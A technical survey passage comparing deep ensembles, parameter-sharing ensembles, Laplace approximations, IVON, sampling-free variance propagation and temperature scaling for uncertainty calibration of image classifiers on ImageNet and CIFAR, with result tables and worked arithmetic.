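Seligmann and colleagues compared predictions with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples that Izmailov and colleagues had computed for CIFAR-10. SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and IVON, each built around a single solution, came closer to those samples than a deep ensemble did. Izmailov and colleagues had found that ensembles came closer than an older variational method, so the ensemble's ranking depends on which methods it is compared with. The use of these samples as a reference is also disputed, because the separate chains disagree with one another.

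### Three ViT-B/16 networks on ImageNet

Most ensemble results on ImageNet are for convolutional networks. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a paper on a software library of the same name, trained an ensemble of three ViT-B/16 networks. For each member, they separately pretrained a network to classify ImageNet-21k, which has 13.2 million images in 19,167 classes, for 90 epochs, then replaced its classification head and fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet. By our arithmetic, pretraining one member used as many images as 924 epochs of training on ordinary ImageNet.

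They tested on 99% of the validation images. In the table, "images kept at 5% error" is the share of images the network can classify, starting with those it is most confident about, before more than 5% of its answers are wrong. The last two columns show how well confidence separates ImageNet images from unfamiliar ones.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Images kept at 5% error | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
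|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.2% | 0.780 | 0.908 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.2% | 0.777 | 0.904 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 67.6% | 0.788 | 0.921 |
| Deep ensemble, temperature-scaled | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 67.9% | 0.780 | 0.912 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 62.0% | 0.764 | 0.898 |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 65.7% | 0.781 | 0.891 |

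The paper labels its ECE column as a percentage, but the values must be fractions. We estimate that even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of a few tenths of a percent on 49,500 images by chance alone, far more than 0.01%.

The ensemble's 1.5-point gain in accuracy is about eight times the statistical error from the size of the test set. The ensemble can also answer 3.4% more of the images at the same error rate. However, its calibration got worse because the members were already well calibrated. For any image, the highest probability in the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If the members' average confidence matched their accuracy of 80.7%, the ensemble's average confidence could be at most 80.7%, which is at least 1.5 points below its accuracy of 82.2% (our derivation).

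Temperature scaling removed the extra calibration error, but also nearly all of the gain on near images and about two thirds of the gain on far ones. A deployed system can avoid this trade-off with almost no extra computation by reporting the scaled probabilities as confidence and using the unscaled ones to flag unfamiliar images.

### Several members inside one network

The two less resource-intensive methods in the table need only one forward pass. Packed-Ensembles divides every layer into M groups that don't exchange information, so one wide network contains M narrow ones. If the layers are α times as wide as in the original network, each member has α/M of the original width and (α/M)² of the original number of weights. Together, the members have α²/M times as many weights as the original. With four members, α = 2 gives the same number of weights as one ordinary network, and α = 4 gives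 the same number as a full ensemble of four (our derivation).

In MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output), the M ensemble members share every layer except the first and last. During training, the network receives M different images at once and learns to classify each with a separate output layer. At prediction time, it receives the same image M times and averages the M predictions.

Neither Packed-Ensembles nor MIMO beat the single network's accuracy. Packed-Ensembles lost 1.4 points, probably because each of its members is too small to learn ImageNet well. Lafage and colleagues suspected the same cause when their packed ensemble did worse than a full one at labelling every pixel of a street scene. MIMO's accuracy was within the statistical error of the single network's. It kept slightly more images at 5% error but was worse at recognising far images.

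### Members that share a pretrained network

BatchEnsemble gives all members one weight matrix W and lets each member rescale it. Member m uses

Wₘ = W ∘ (bₘ aₘᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and aₘ and bₘ are two vectors that belong to the member. In the widest layers of ViT-B/16, this adds about 3,800 numbers per member to a matrix of 2.4 million.

Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, add a correction to the shared weights instead of rescaling them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a technique for fine-tuning large models cheaply. It keeps the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W₀. In a LoRA-Ensemble, each member has its own pair:

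hₘ = W₀x + BₘAₘx

Here x is the layer's input and hₘ is the member's output. Mühlematter and colleagues apply this to the four matrices in each attention step and give each member its own classification head. The members differ because their thin matrices start from different random values.

A third approach adds noise only at the normalisation layers, which multiply each of a network's internal features by a learned factor γ and add a learned offset β. Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Make Me a BNN*, replace γ with γ(1 + ε), where ε is a new standard Gaussian draw for each feature. They retrain only γ and β for a few epochs, and repeat this three or four times from the same downloaded network. To stop the copies from converging to the same solution, each copy's loss gives extra weight to its own random selection of classes.

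The noise is large, with a standard deviation equal to γ. By our arithmetic, this is the same relative variation as dropping half of the features at random and doubling the rest. As with Monte Carlo dropout, this relative variation does not shrink as the training set grows.

The table shows what each method would store for ViT-B/16 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. We calculated all the figures, using LoRA matrices A and B of rank 8, which means that the shorter side of each matrix has 8 entries.

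| | Numbers per member | Total for 16 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 86.6 million | 5.5 GB |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 1.36 million | 0.43 GB |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.15 million | 0.36 GB |
| Noise on normalisation layers | 0.04 million | 0.35 GB |

More than half of each LoRA member is its classification head, which is large because ImageNet has so many classes.

### What sharing saves

Mühlematter and colleagues report that a 16-member LoRA-Ensemble needs nine times less memory for prediction than 16 separate networks, 2.4 GB compared with 23 GB for all 16 together. Separate networks that take turns on the GPU need only 1.4 GB at any moment. Their advantage is larger in training, where they used 2.1 GB for one member at a time, compared with 16.6 GB for the LoRA members trained together. Training took about 1,830 seconds per epoch in both cases.

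The LoRA-Ensemble mainly saves disk space and prediction time. It took 15 milliseconds to process a single image, while the 16 separate networks took 83. Part of this speedup comes from running the members in parallel on a GPU that one image barely occupies. Each member still needs its own forward pass, so the advantage should shrink with large batches.

### Results of sharing on transformers

Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, pretrained on ImageNet, on several other datasets. The table shows their results for ensembles of 16 members on CIFAR-100 and four members on iNaturalist 2017. iNaturalist 2017 is closer to ImageNet in size, with 675,170 photographs of 5,089 species.

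| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | ECE | iNaturalist accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 1.181 | 0.145 | 42.6% | 0.293 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.671 | 0.014 | 47.7% | 0.096 |
| BatchEnsemble | 68.8% | 1.093 | 0.102 | not reported | not reported |
| Separate networks | 79.8% | 0.745 | 0.100 | 49.6% | 0.199 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.587 | 0.035 | 49.3% | 0.045 |

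Much of the LoRA-Ensemble's advantage comes from LoRA rather than ensembling. A single network with LoRA was better calibrated on both datasets than an ensemble of fully fine-tuned networks, probably because it trains fewer weights and overfits less. Ensembling raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2.9 points but increased ECE from 0.014 to 0.035, again because the ensemble was underconfident. When Mühlematter and colleagues also trained the shared weights, accuracy on iNaturalist fell from 49.3% to 44.0% and ECE rose to 0.249. They suspect that the members had become nearly identical.

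In the test on photographs of skin lesions, the choice of starting network affected accuracy more than ensembling did. A 16-member LoRA-Ensemble of the 86-million-weight transformer reached 88.0% accuracy. A single ordinary transformer with 5 million weights and smaller patches reached 89.0%, though its ECE was 0.096, against 0.037 for the ensemble. Separate networks were more accurate than LoRA members for the two smaller transformers and less accurate for the largest.

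BatchEnsemble lost 7.8 points on CIFAR-100 with transformers, but with a convolutional ResNet-18 it came within 0.3 points of a single network.

Unlike Mühlematter and colleagues, Franchi and colleagues tested on ImageNet itself. The AUROC in their table measures how well confidence separates ImageNet images from pictures of textures.

| | ResNet-50 accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ViT accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
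|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.8% | 0.121 | 0.809 | 80.0% | 0.052 | 0.841 |
| BatchEnsemble | 75.9% | 0.035 | 0.816 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| MIMO | 77.6% | 0.147 | 0.816 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Laplace approximation | 80.4% | 0.443 | 0.759 | 81.0% | 0.108 | 0.831 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.233 | 0.834 | 81.7% | 0.135 | 0.855 |
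| Noise on normalisation layers | 79.5% | 0.097 | 0.820 | 80.6% | 0.043 | 0.854 |

On the transformer, adding noise to the normalisation layers detected textures almost as well as the deep ensemble, with a third of its calibration error. The deep ensemble was 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and its poor expected calibration error (ECE) is probably due to underconfidence that scaling with a single temperature would correct.

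The comparison with the single network is less reliable. A Laplace approximation rarely changes the top predicted class, so it should not raise the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 2.6 points. The networks in different rows probably started from different downloaded weights. If the transformer that Franchi and colleagues modified had about 81.0% accuracy, their method lowered its accuracy instead of raising it by 0.6 points. They also found that their results varied five times as much between runs as those of a standard network, and that the copies in their method disagreed less than the members of a deep ensemble.

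### Making each member Bayesian

Methods such as SWAG cover the spread around one solution, and applying them to each member of an ensemble extends this to several solutions. Seligmann and colleagues tested this combination on six datasets whose test data come from a different source than the training data, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras. On the three image classification tasks, which used convolutional networks, every ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any method built around one solution. Making the ensemble members Bayesian improved the results only a little more.

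Ensembling a fine-tuned transformer, DistilBERT, brought almost no benefit on two text classification tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all members stayed near the pretrained weights and reached the same solution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional members also started from one pretrained network. Ensembling does help some other transformers. Mühlematter and colleagues found that it improved separately fine-tuned vision transformers by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 and reduced the NLL of BERT, another language model, from 0.345 to 0.234.

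Jordahn and colleagues ranked five kinds of ensemble member by NLL on ordinary test data, to see how the ranking changes with ensemble size. They trained each network 30 times, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules, and built ensembles of up to 20 members. The table gives the average rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Weight averaging uses only the mean of SWAG's Gaussian, and the method in the last row refines the last-layer Laplace approximation into a more flexible distribution.

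| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight averaging | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Refined last-layer Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

SWAG was clearly best with one or two members, but ordinary networks were best from ten members on. Drawing more samples from each member did not change this, but narrowing each member's Gaussian usually helped. A likely reason is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member to give good probabilities on its own, and averaging well-calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident. The same effect raised the ECE of the three ViT-B/16 networks.

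Even in large ensembles, Bayesian members remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar data, but their predictions on ordinary data were worse. The two studies are therefore compatible, since Seligmann and colleagues tested mainly on data from new sources.

Jordahn and colleagues advise adding ordinary members to the ensemble when there is enough memory, since these are also simpler to train and tune. When only a few members can be run at prediction time, they suggest considering a last-layer Laplace approximation on each, because it adds little storage, about 6 MB per member for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with Kronecker factors. Five SWAG members with 20 deviations each would take 38 GB, as much as 110 ordinary networks (our arithmetic). Jordahn and colleagues did not test on ImageNet or on vision transformers, but their advice for small ensembles fits that setting, where training even a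 third member takes a great deal of computation.

### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues question whether ensembles offer anything that a bigger network does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the usual test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81.

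One study plotted the accuracy, NLL and Brier score of 78 published ImageNet networks on ordinary test images against their scores on newly collected or corrupted images. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks on all three measures, so an ensemble did as well on the new or corrupted images as one would expect from a single network with the same score on the ordinary ones. This also held for ensembles that mixed architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout, MIMO and BatchEnsemble.

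The finding compares networks of equal performance, and Abe and colleagues concede that training a larger single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given model. Adding trainable weights to a single network does not always help. Mühlematter and colleagues gave one network almost as many trainable LoRA weights as their 16-member ensemble, and it reached 77.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.5% for the ensemble and 79.6% for a single small LoRA network.

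The ensemble also needs less memory to train. Three ViT-B/16 networks have 260 million weights in total, somewhat fewer than one ViT-L/32. With Adam, the weights, gradients and running averages take 4.9 GB for the ViT-L/32 and 1.4 GB for each ViT-B/16, and the ensemble's networks can be trained one at a time (our arithmetic).

A single network also has no members whose disagreement can be measured, and this matters for joint predictions. On the joint prediction of 40 labels drawn from five ImageNet images, the ensemble of five ResNet-50s had a loss of 26.9. A single network would need an ordinary NLL of 0.67 to match that, although the ensemble's own NLL was 0.815 (our arithmetic). A single network that only matched the ensemble's ordinary NLL would therefore do worse on this test.

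It is still unclear whether an ensemble of vision transformers does better on ImageNet than a single larger transformer trained with the same computing budget. The benchmark by Lafage and colleagues does not answer this question, because they trained three ViT-B/16 networks but no larger transformer with the same total budget.

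## Predicting in one forward pass instead of many

An ensemble runs every member on every image. Predicting with a posterior over weights is usually slower still, because it takes more samples than an ensemble has members. IVON's ImageNet results, for example, averaged the predictions of 64 sampled networks for each image. A posterior that fits easily in memory can therefore still be too slow to use.

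### Which part has to run again

Each weight sample requires rerunning the network from the first uncertain layer onwards. This means the whole network if every weight is uncertain or if Monte Carlo dropout is used in the early layers. If only the last two of a transformer's 12 blocks are uncertain, the first ten can run once and each sample takes about a sixth of a forward pass. Last-layer methods repeat only the final matrix product. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 50 samples then take 38 million multiplications, 0.2% of one forward pass (our arithmetic).

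Software does not always take advantage of this. Li, Klasson and colleagues, in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, timed a ViT-Base with a last-layer Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, one image at a time on an Nvidia H100. The plain network took 3.7 milliseconds, the linearised formula with the Jacobian 5.5, and sampling 188.7. Their vision transformer experiments used 50 samples, since results stopped improving beyond that number. Each sample therefore took about 3.8 milliseconds, so the library evidently reran the whole network each time, although only the last layer had changed. The 188.7 milliseconds reflect that implementation rather than last-layer sampling in general.

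Methods that sample weights throughout a network must run the whole network once for each sample. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark on language models with up to 14 billion weights, the sampling methods ran the entire model ten times per prediction. The Laplace approximation in that benchmark needed no samples but was still slower than the ordinary model.

Sampling can at least stop early on easy images. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) keep a lower and an upper bound on the average probability of each class and tighten them as samples arrive. They stop when the leading class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. Ordinary confidence intervals would be unsafe here because repeated checking gives many chances to stop by chance alone. Denoodt and Hess's bounds hold at all checks simultaneously with 95% probability.

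They tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, using a ResNet-18 with a diagonal Laplace approximation over all its weights. Half of the images needed 24 samples or fewer, and the average was 48.6. About a tenth were still undecided at the cap of 200. The chosen class matched a 1,000-sample reference on 99.8% of images. Using the same number of samples for every image took 136 samples to reach that agreement. Time per image on an A100 fell from 0.566 to 0.253 seconds, which is still about 60 times as long as one run (our arithmetic). The guarantee covers only which class has the highest average probability, not whether that class is right.

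### Passing a Gaussian through the layers

Li and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Their method runs the network once, but each internal feature carries a mean and a variance instead of a single value:

1. In a linear layer, the output means come from the mean weights and mean inputs, as usual. If input i has mean aᵢ and variance sᵢ, and its weight to output k has mean wₖᵢ and variance vₖᵢ, the variance of output k is Σᵢ (aᵢ²vₖᵢ + wₖᵢ²sᵢ + vₖᵢsᵢ), plus the variance of the bias.
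2. At an activation function g, the method replaces the curve with its tangent at the mean m. The new mean is g(m), and the variance is multiplied by the squared slope at m.
3. In an attention step, the means alone determine how much each patch draws from every other patch. Only the vectors that the step combines carry variance.
4. At a skip connection, the two variances add up, as if the two inputs were independent.
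5. At the end, a formula turns the Gaussian over the outputs into probabilities, after multiplying the variances by one factor fitted on held-out images.

Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3 that each have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its output has mean 0.7 and variance 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. A ReLU activation, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, leaves the mean and variance unchanged. Multiplying by a second weight of 2, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.205, or a standard deviation of 0.45 (our arithmetic).

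This recipe assumes a diagonal posterior. Its fastest form also ignores correlations between features, and needs about as many operations as a forward pass. By our arithmetic, a full covariance over the weights would require about 5.6 trillion operations for a single patch in the widest layer of ViT-B/16, 300 times as many as the entire network needs for the whole image. Li and colleagues also derived a version for Kronecker factors, but used diagonal posteriors for their large networks.

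*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) keeps the attention pattern fixed because treating it as uncertain is unstable and much slower. When the pattern was uncertain, the variances grew quickly with the number of layers, because each layer multiplied uncertain quantities by one another.

### Results on a vision transformer

Li and colleagues started with a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned the attention layers of its last two blocks on other datasets, and treated only those layers as uncertain. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet-R to limit the memory needed for the Laplace approximation.

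| | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet-R NLL | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 50 samples | 0.520 | 0.114 | 1.262 | 0.133 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 0.499 | 0.081 | 1.210 | 0.103 |
| Laplace, layer by layer | 0.426 | 0.017 | 1.192 | 0.089 |
| IVON, 50 samples | 0.568 | 0.047 | 1.135 | 0.037 |
| IVON, layer by layer | 0.451 | 0.023 | 1.080 | 0.037 |

Accuracy was about the same in all cases. One pass took 4.35 milliseconds, compared with 190.8 for 50 Laplace samples and 17.2 for the linearised network.

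Surprisingly, the approximation beats the average it approximates, most likely because of the factor in step 5, which Li and colleagues describe fitting only for their own method. This factor works much like a temperature, but their tables include no temperature-scaled network for comparison. The results show that the method is fast and well calibrated after tuning, but give little evidence of how closely it follows the true average.

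On GPT-2, the layer-by-layer method sometimes gave results far from those of sampling. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was right 41.6% of the time with a Laplace posterior, worse than a coin toss, while sampling reached 66.5% and the linearised network 72.0%.

In the same experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 85.3% with an uncertain last layer and 87.9% with uncertain attention layers. This seems to favour treating more than the last layer as uncertain, but the last-layer network had also adapted less to the new task, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers that they later treated as uncertain.

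Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared linearising all the weights with linearising only the last layer. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the two gave equally good uncertainty estimates, and the last layer needed far less time and memory. In their theory, which describes randomly initialised networks, the last layer does worse only when there are many more training points than features per layer. ViT-B/16 on ImageNet is such a case, with 1.28 million training images and 768 features. In their experiments, however, the disadvantage disappeared after training.

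### Why the softmax has no closed-form average

Last-layer Laplace, SNGP, heteroscedastic classifiers and the layer-by-layer method all arrive at a Gaussian over the C outputs. To get probabilities, one has to average the softmax over that Gaussian. The softmax raises e to the power of each output and divides by the sum of the results. The average of e^y for a Gaussian y with mean μ and variance σ² is known exactly:

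E[e^y] = e^(μ + σ²/2)

No formula exists for the average of the ratio, because the sum in the denominator is also random and contains the numerator.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) examines the shortcut of dividing the average softmax numerator by the average denominator. This is exact only if the denominator is constant. In a softmax network it is far from constant, and it grew into the billions during training. If all logits have the same variance σ², the factor e^(σ²/2) cancels, so the shortcut returns the plain network's prediction and the uncertainty has no effect.

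A better-known formula, the mean-field approximation, divides each output by √(1 + πσ²/8) before the softmax, where σ² is the variance of that output. For example, suppose two classes have outputs 2 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The plain network gives the first class a probability of 0.88. The true average probability is also 0.88 if the two outputs always move together, but 0.82 if they vary independently. The mean-field formula gives 0.84 in both cases because it ignores the correlation between outputs (our arithmetic).

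*laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for Laplace approximations, lists another option, the Laplace bridge, which converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities whose average is easy to compute. The paper recommends the bridge for large variances on the grounds that it is often the best calibrated. But Mucsányi and colleagues found it much worse calibrated than sampling for a CIFAR-10 network with a Laplace approximation, with an ECE of 0.593 against 0.010 for 1,000 samples. This disagreement is a good reason to check any such formula against samples before relying on it.

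### How the cost grows with the number of classes

Sampling the outputs directly avoids rerunning the network, but it first requires decomposing a general C-by-C covariance for each image, which takes about C³/3 operations. For ImageNet that is 330 million operations, or 8% of a ResNet-50 pass, and the matrix takes 4 MB. With the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k, it is 3.1 trillion operations, or about 750 passes, and 1.8 GB per image (our arithmetic). Last-layer Laplace with Kronecker factors avoids most of this because its covariance is the same for every image apart from a scale factor, so one decomposition is enough for all images.

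If the covariance is diagonal, drawing S samples of the outputs for C classes takes S × C numbers. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Mucsányi and colleagues found that drawing 1,000 samples added 6 to 8% to the time of the forward pass, and 100 samples added about 1% in large batches. Speed is therefore a weak reason to use a closed formula with a thousand classes, but a strong one with tens of thousands of classes or a very small network.

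Linearising a whole network scales worse because it needs a backward pass for each class. In the timings by Li and colleagues, this added 13.5 milliseconds for ten classes, even though only two blocks were treated as uncertain. If the added time grew in proportion to the number of classes, a thousand classes would add 1.35 seconds per image (our arithmetic).

### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues replace the output function instead of approximating its average. Their function maps each output separately to a value between 0 and 1, then divides each value by the sum of all of them. One choice for the mapping is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, whose average over a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² is exactly Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). The other is the logistic sigmoid, whose average is close to sigmoid(μ/√(1 + πσ²/8)). The predicted probability of a class is its averaged value divided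 by the sum of the averaged values for all classes.

Suppose the outputs for three classes are 2, −3 and −3. The sigmoid gives 0.881, 0.047 and 0.047, and dividing by their sum makes the first probability 0.90. If each output has a variance of 1, averaging the sigmoid over that uncertainty gives 0.845, 0.073 and 0.073, and the first probability falls to 0.85 (our arithmetic). The division still replaces an average of ratios with a ratio of averages, but this causes less error here because training pushes one value towards 1 and the others towards 0, which keeps the sum near 1. They also prove a bound on the error in which the part due to the sigmoid formula does not grow with the number of classes.

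The method requires retraining, so it does not suit a downloaded network that must stay unchanged. Mucsányi and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more epochs on ImageNet, with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. With the sigmoid and a last-layer Laplace approximation, the formula gave an ECE of 0.010, against 0.015 for 1,000 samples from the same Gaussian. With Φ instead of the sigmoid, the two were practically equal. Part of the improvement over softmax networks comes from the new loss, since the sigmoid network had a lower NLL than the softmax one (0.915 against 0.937) even without Bayesian treatment.

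They also tested a small vision transformer on ImageNet.

| | NLL, softmax | NLL, Φ | NLL, sigmoid | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, Φ | Accuracy, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.820 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 79.6% | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| HET | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.882 | 78.6% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| SNGP | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 78.9% | 80.7% | 80.0% |

Φ performed better than the softmax with all three methods, while the sigmoid performed slightly worse than the softmax with HET. To test the formulas themselves, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each one with an average over 10,000 samples. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average was 0.006 for both new functions, 0.033 for the mean-field softmax and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge. None of these formulas represents correlations between classes, which they name as the main limitation of their own formulas.

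### Correcting the layer-by-layer means

Approximating an activation function by its tangent at the mean input causes systematic errors. Suppose the input to a ReLU has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The tangent at −0.1 is flat, so the layer-by-layer method gives an output of zero with no uncertainty. But the input is positive 42% of the time, and the output has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.26 (our arithmetic).

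Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out a consequence. With tangents everywhere, the means inside the network are identical to those of the plain network, and uncertainty only enters at the very end. Their method, calibrated variance propagation (CVP), makes three changes:

- It uses the exact mean and variance of each activation function for a Gaussian input.
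- At normalisation layers, which divide features by their spread, it adds the average variance of the features to the squared spread. If the squared spread of the means is 1 and the average variance is 0.5, CVP divides by 1.22 instead of 1.
- It multiplies the variances by a separate factor at each of several layers and fits these factors on held-out images.

They tested it on networks trained with IVON, including the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Shen and colleagues trained. Times in the table are relative to one run with sampled weights. "Kept" is again the share of images the network can answer, here with an error rate of at most 1%.

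| | ResNet-50, ImageNet: time | NLL | ECE | Kept | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100: time | NLL | ECE | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.035 | 23.7% | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.046 | 52.8% |
| Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.013 | 23.5% | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.028 | 51.9% |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.012 | 22.2% | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.027 | 54.2% |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 0.89 | 0.016 | 23.0% | 4.0 | 0.46 | 0.020 | 56.0% |
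| Layer by layer, tangents | 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.014 | 23.3% | 2.3 | 0.48 | 0.030 | 51.3% |
| CVP | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 23.8% | 2.6 | 0.42 | 0.019 | 56.9% |

On the transformer, CVP did better than using four samples on every measure, and took less time. On ImageNet the gain was small. NLL fell by 0.02 and accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.5%, while ECE and the share of images kept were about the same as with temperature scaling or the mean weights. The transformer was pretrained and its task had 100 classes, so the larger gain there may not carry over to a transformer on ImageNet.

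CVP did best where a system has to decide when not to answer. On a task of judging whether a sentence about two photographs is true, it could answer 14.6% of the questions with an error rate of at most 0.5%, compared with 8.2% for the version with tangents. Removing all the fitted factors nearly doubled the average ECE over six benchmarks, from 0.022 to 0.041.

The tangent method took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long as one sampled run in these tests, but only 1.2 times as long as the plain network in the tests by Li and colleagues. The difference is probably because Wieczorek and colleagues treat all weights as uncertain, so variances pass through every layer instead of two blocks. Both methods need roughly twice the memory of a plain forward pass.

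### A service that allows twice the base time

Suppose a service classifies single images with a ViT-Base on an H100 and may take at most twice as long as the plain network. The plain network takes 3.7 milliseconds, so the limit is about 7.5 milliseconds. Li and colleagues measured most of the times below, using ten classes. We estimated the rest. For CVP and for sampling the outputs, our estimates assume that ratios measured on other hardware also hold on the H100.

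| | Time per image | Multiple of base time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain last layer, layer by layer | 3.8 ms | 1.0 |
| Uncertain last layer, 1,000 samples of the outputs | about 4.0 ms | 1.1 |
| Two uncertain blocks, layer by layer | 4.35 ms | 1.2 |
| Uncertain last layer, linearised formula | 5.5 ms | 1.5 |
| Two stored weight samples | about 7.5 ms | 2.0 |
| Two fresh IVON samples | about 8.3 ms | 2.2 |
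| All weights uncertain, CVP | about 10.8 ms | 2.9 |
| Two uncertain blocks, linearised network | 17.2 ms | 4.6 |
| 50 weight samples | 190.8 ms | 51 |

Two weight samples fit the time limit only if the service has drawn them beforehand, because drawing new weights takes time too. They are also a poor use of that time. On ImageNet, averaging the predictions of two IVON samples gave 76.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the mean weights, because two samples are too few to average out the noise from sampling.

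CVP exceeds the limit when it covers the whole network. Passing variances through only the last two of the 12 blocks would cut the extra time to about a sixth, for a total of roughly 4.9 milliseconds (our arithmetic), but the published gains are for networks with all weights uncertain. The safer choices within the limit are the layer-by-layer method on two blocks and a last-layer method that reuses the features.

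Running several weight samples in parallel on the GPU shortens the wait for one user, but under full load every extra pass takes the place of another image. When images are processed one at a time, the plain network handles about 268 images per second, and using 50 weight samples reduces that to five. By our calculation, maintaining the original rate would then take 51 GPUs instead of one.

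## How much calibration Bayesian methods add on ImageNet beyond temperature scaling

Most of the ImageNet results so far compare a Bayesian method with the plain network it started from. Few include a temperature-scaled network, though these networks did well when tested, and one was slightly better calibrated than SWAG. Only a gain over a temperature-scaled network can justify the memory and computing time of a posterior.

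### One number fitted on held-out images

Before the softmax, a network has one output z for each class. Temperature scaling divides all of them by the same positive number T:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a T below 1 concentrates it. To choose T, one runs the network on held-out images and takes the value that gives the lowest NLL. For example, if the outputs for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.87 without scaling. With T = 2, the outputs become 2, 1 and 0, and that probability falls to 0.67 (our arithmetic).

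The outputs for 25,000 held-out images take up 100 MB. Trying 100 values of the temperature T on them takes 2.5 billion exponentials, about as much work as classifying a handful of images with a ResNet-50. After that, each new image needs 1,000 extra divisions (our arithmetic).

Temperature scaling divides the network's outputs by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Averaging over several networks can change the predicted class, and it raised the accuracy of the ensemble of three ViT-B/16 networks by 1.5 points.

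Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature T to every image. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on every image but is right on 95% of the animals and 65% of the vehicles, with equal numbers of each. Its confidence matches its average accuracy, so the fitted T is close to 1, and the network remains underconfident on animals and overconfident on vehicles.

But changing T can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has an output of 2 for the leading class and 0 for one other class, while a second image has an output of 5 for the leading class and 0 for 15 others. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.45 at T = 2 (our arithmetic). Scores that depend on this ranking, such as AUROC, therefore shift a little after scaling.

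### Nineteen methods on one ResNet-50

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods, including temperature scaling, last-layer Laplace, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SNGP and HET-XL, and scored them on thirteen tasks. On ImageNet they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for 50 more epochs, which brought the plain network to 78.5% accuracy. They tuned the settings on validation images, then ran each method with five random seeds. The study took 1.5 GPU-years on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards.

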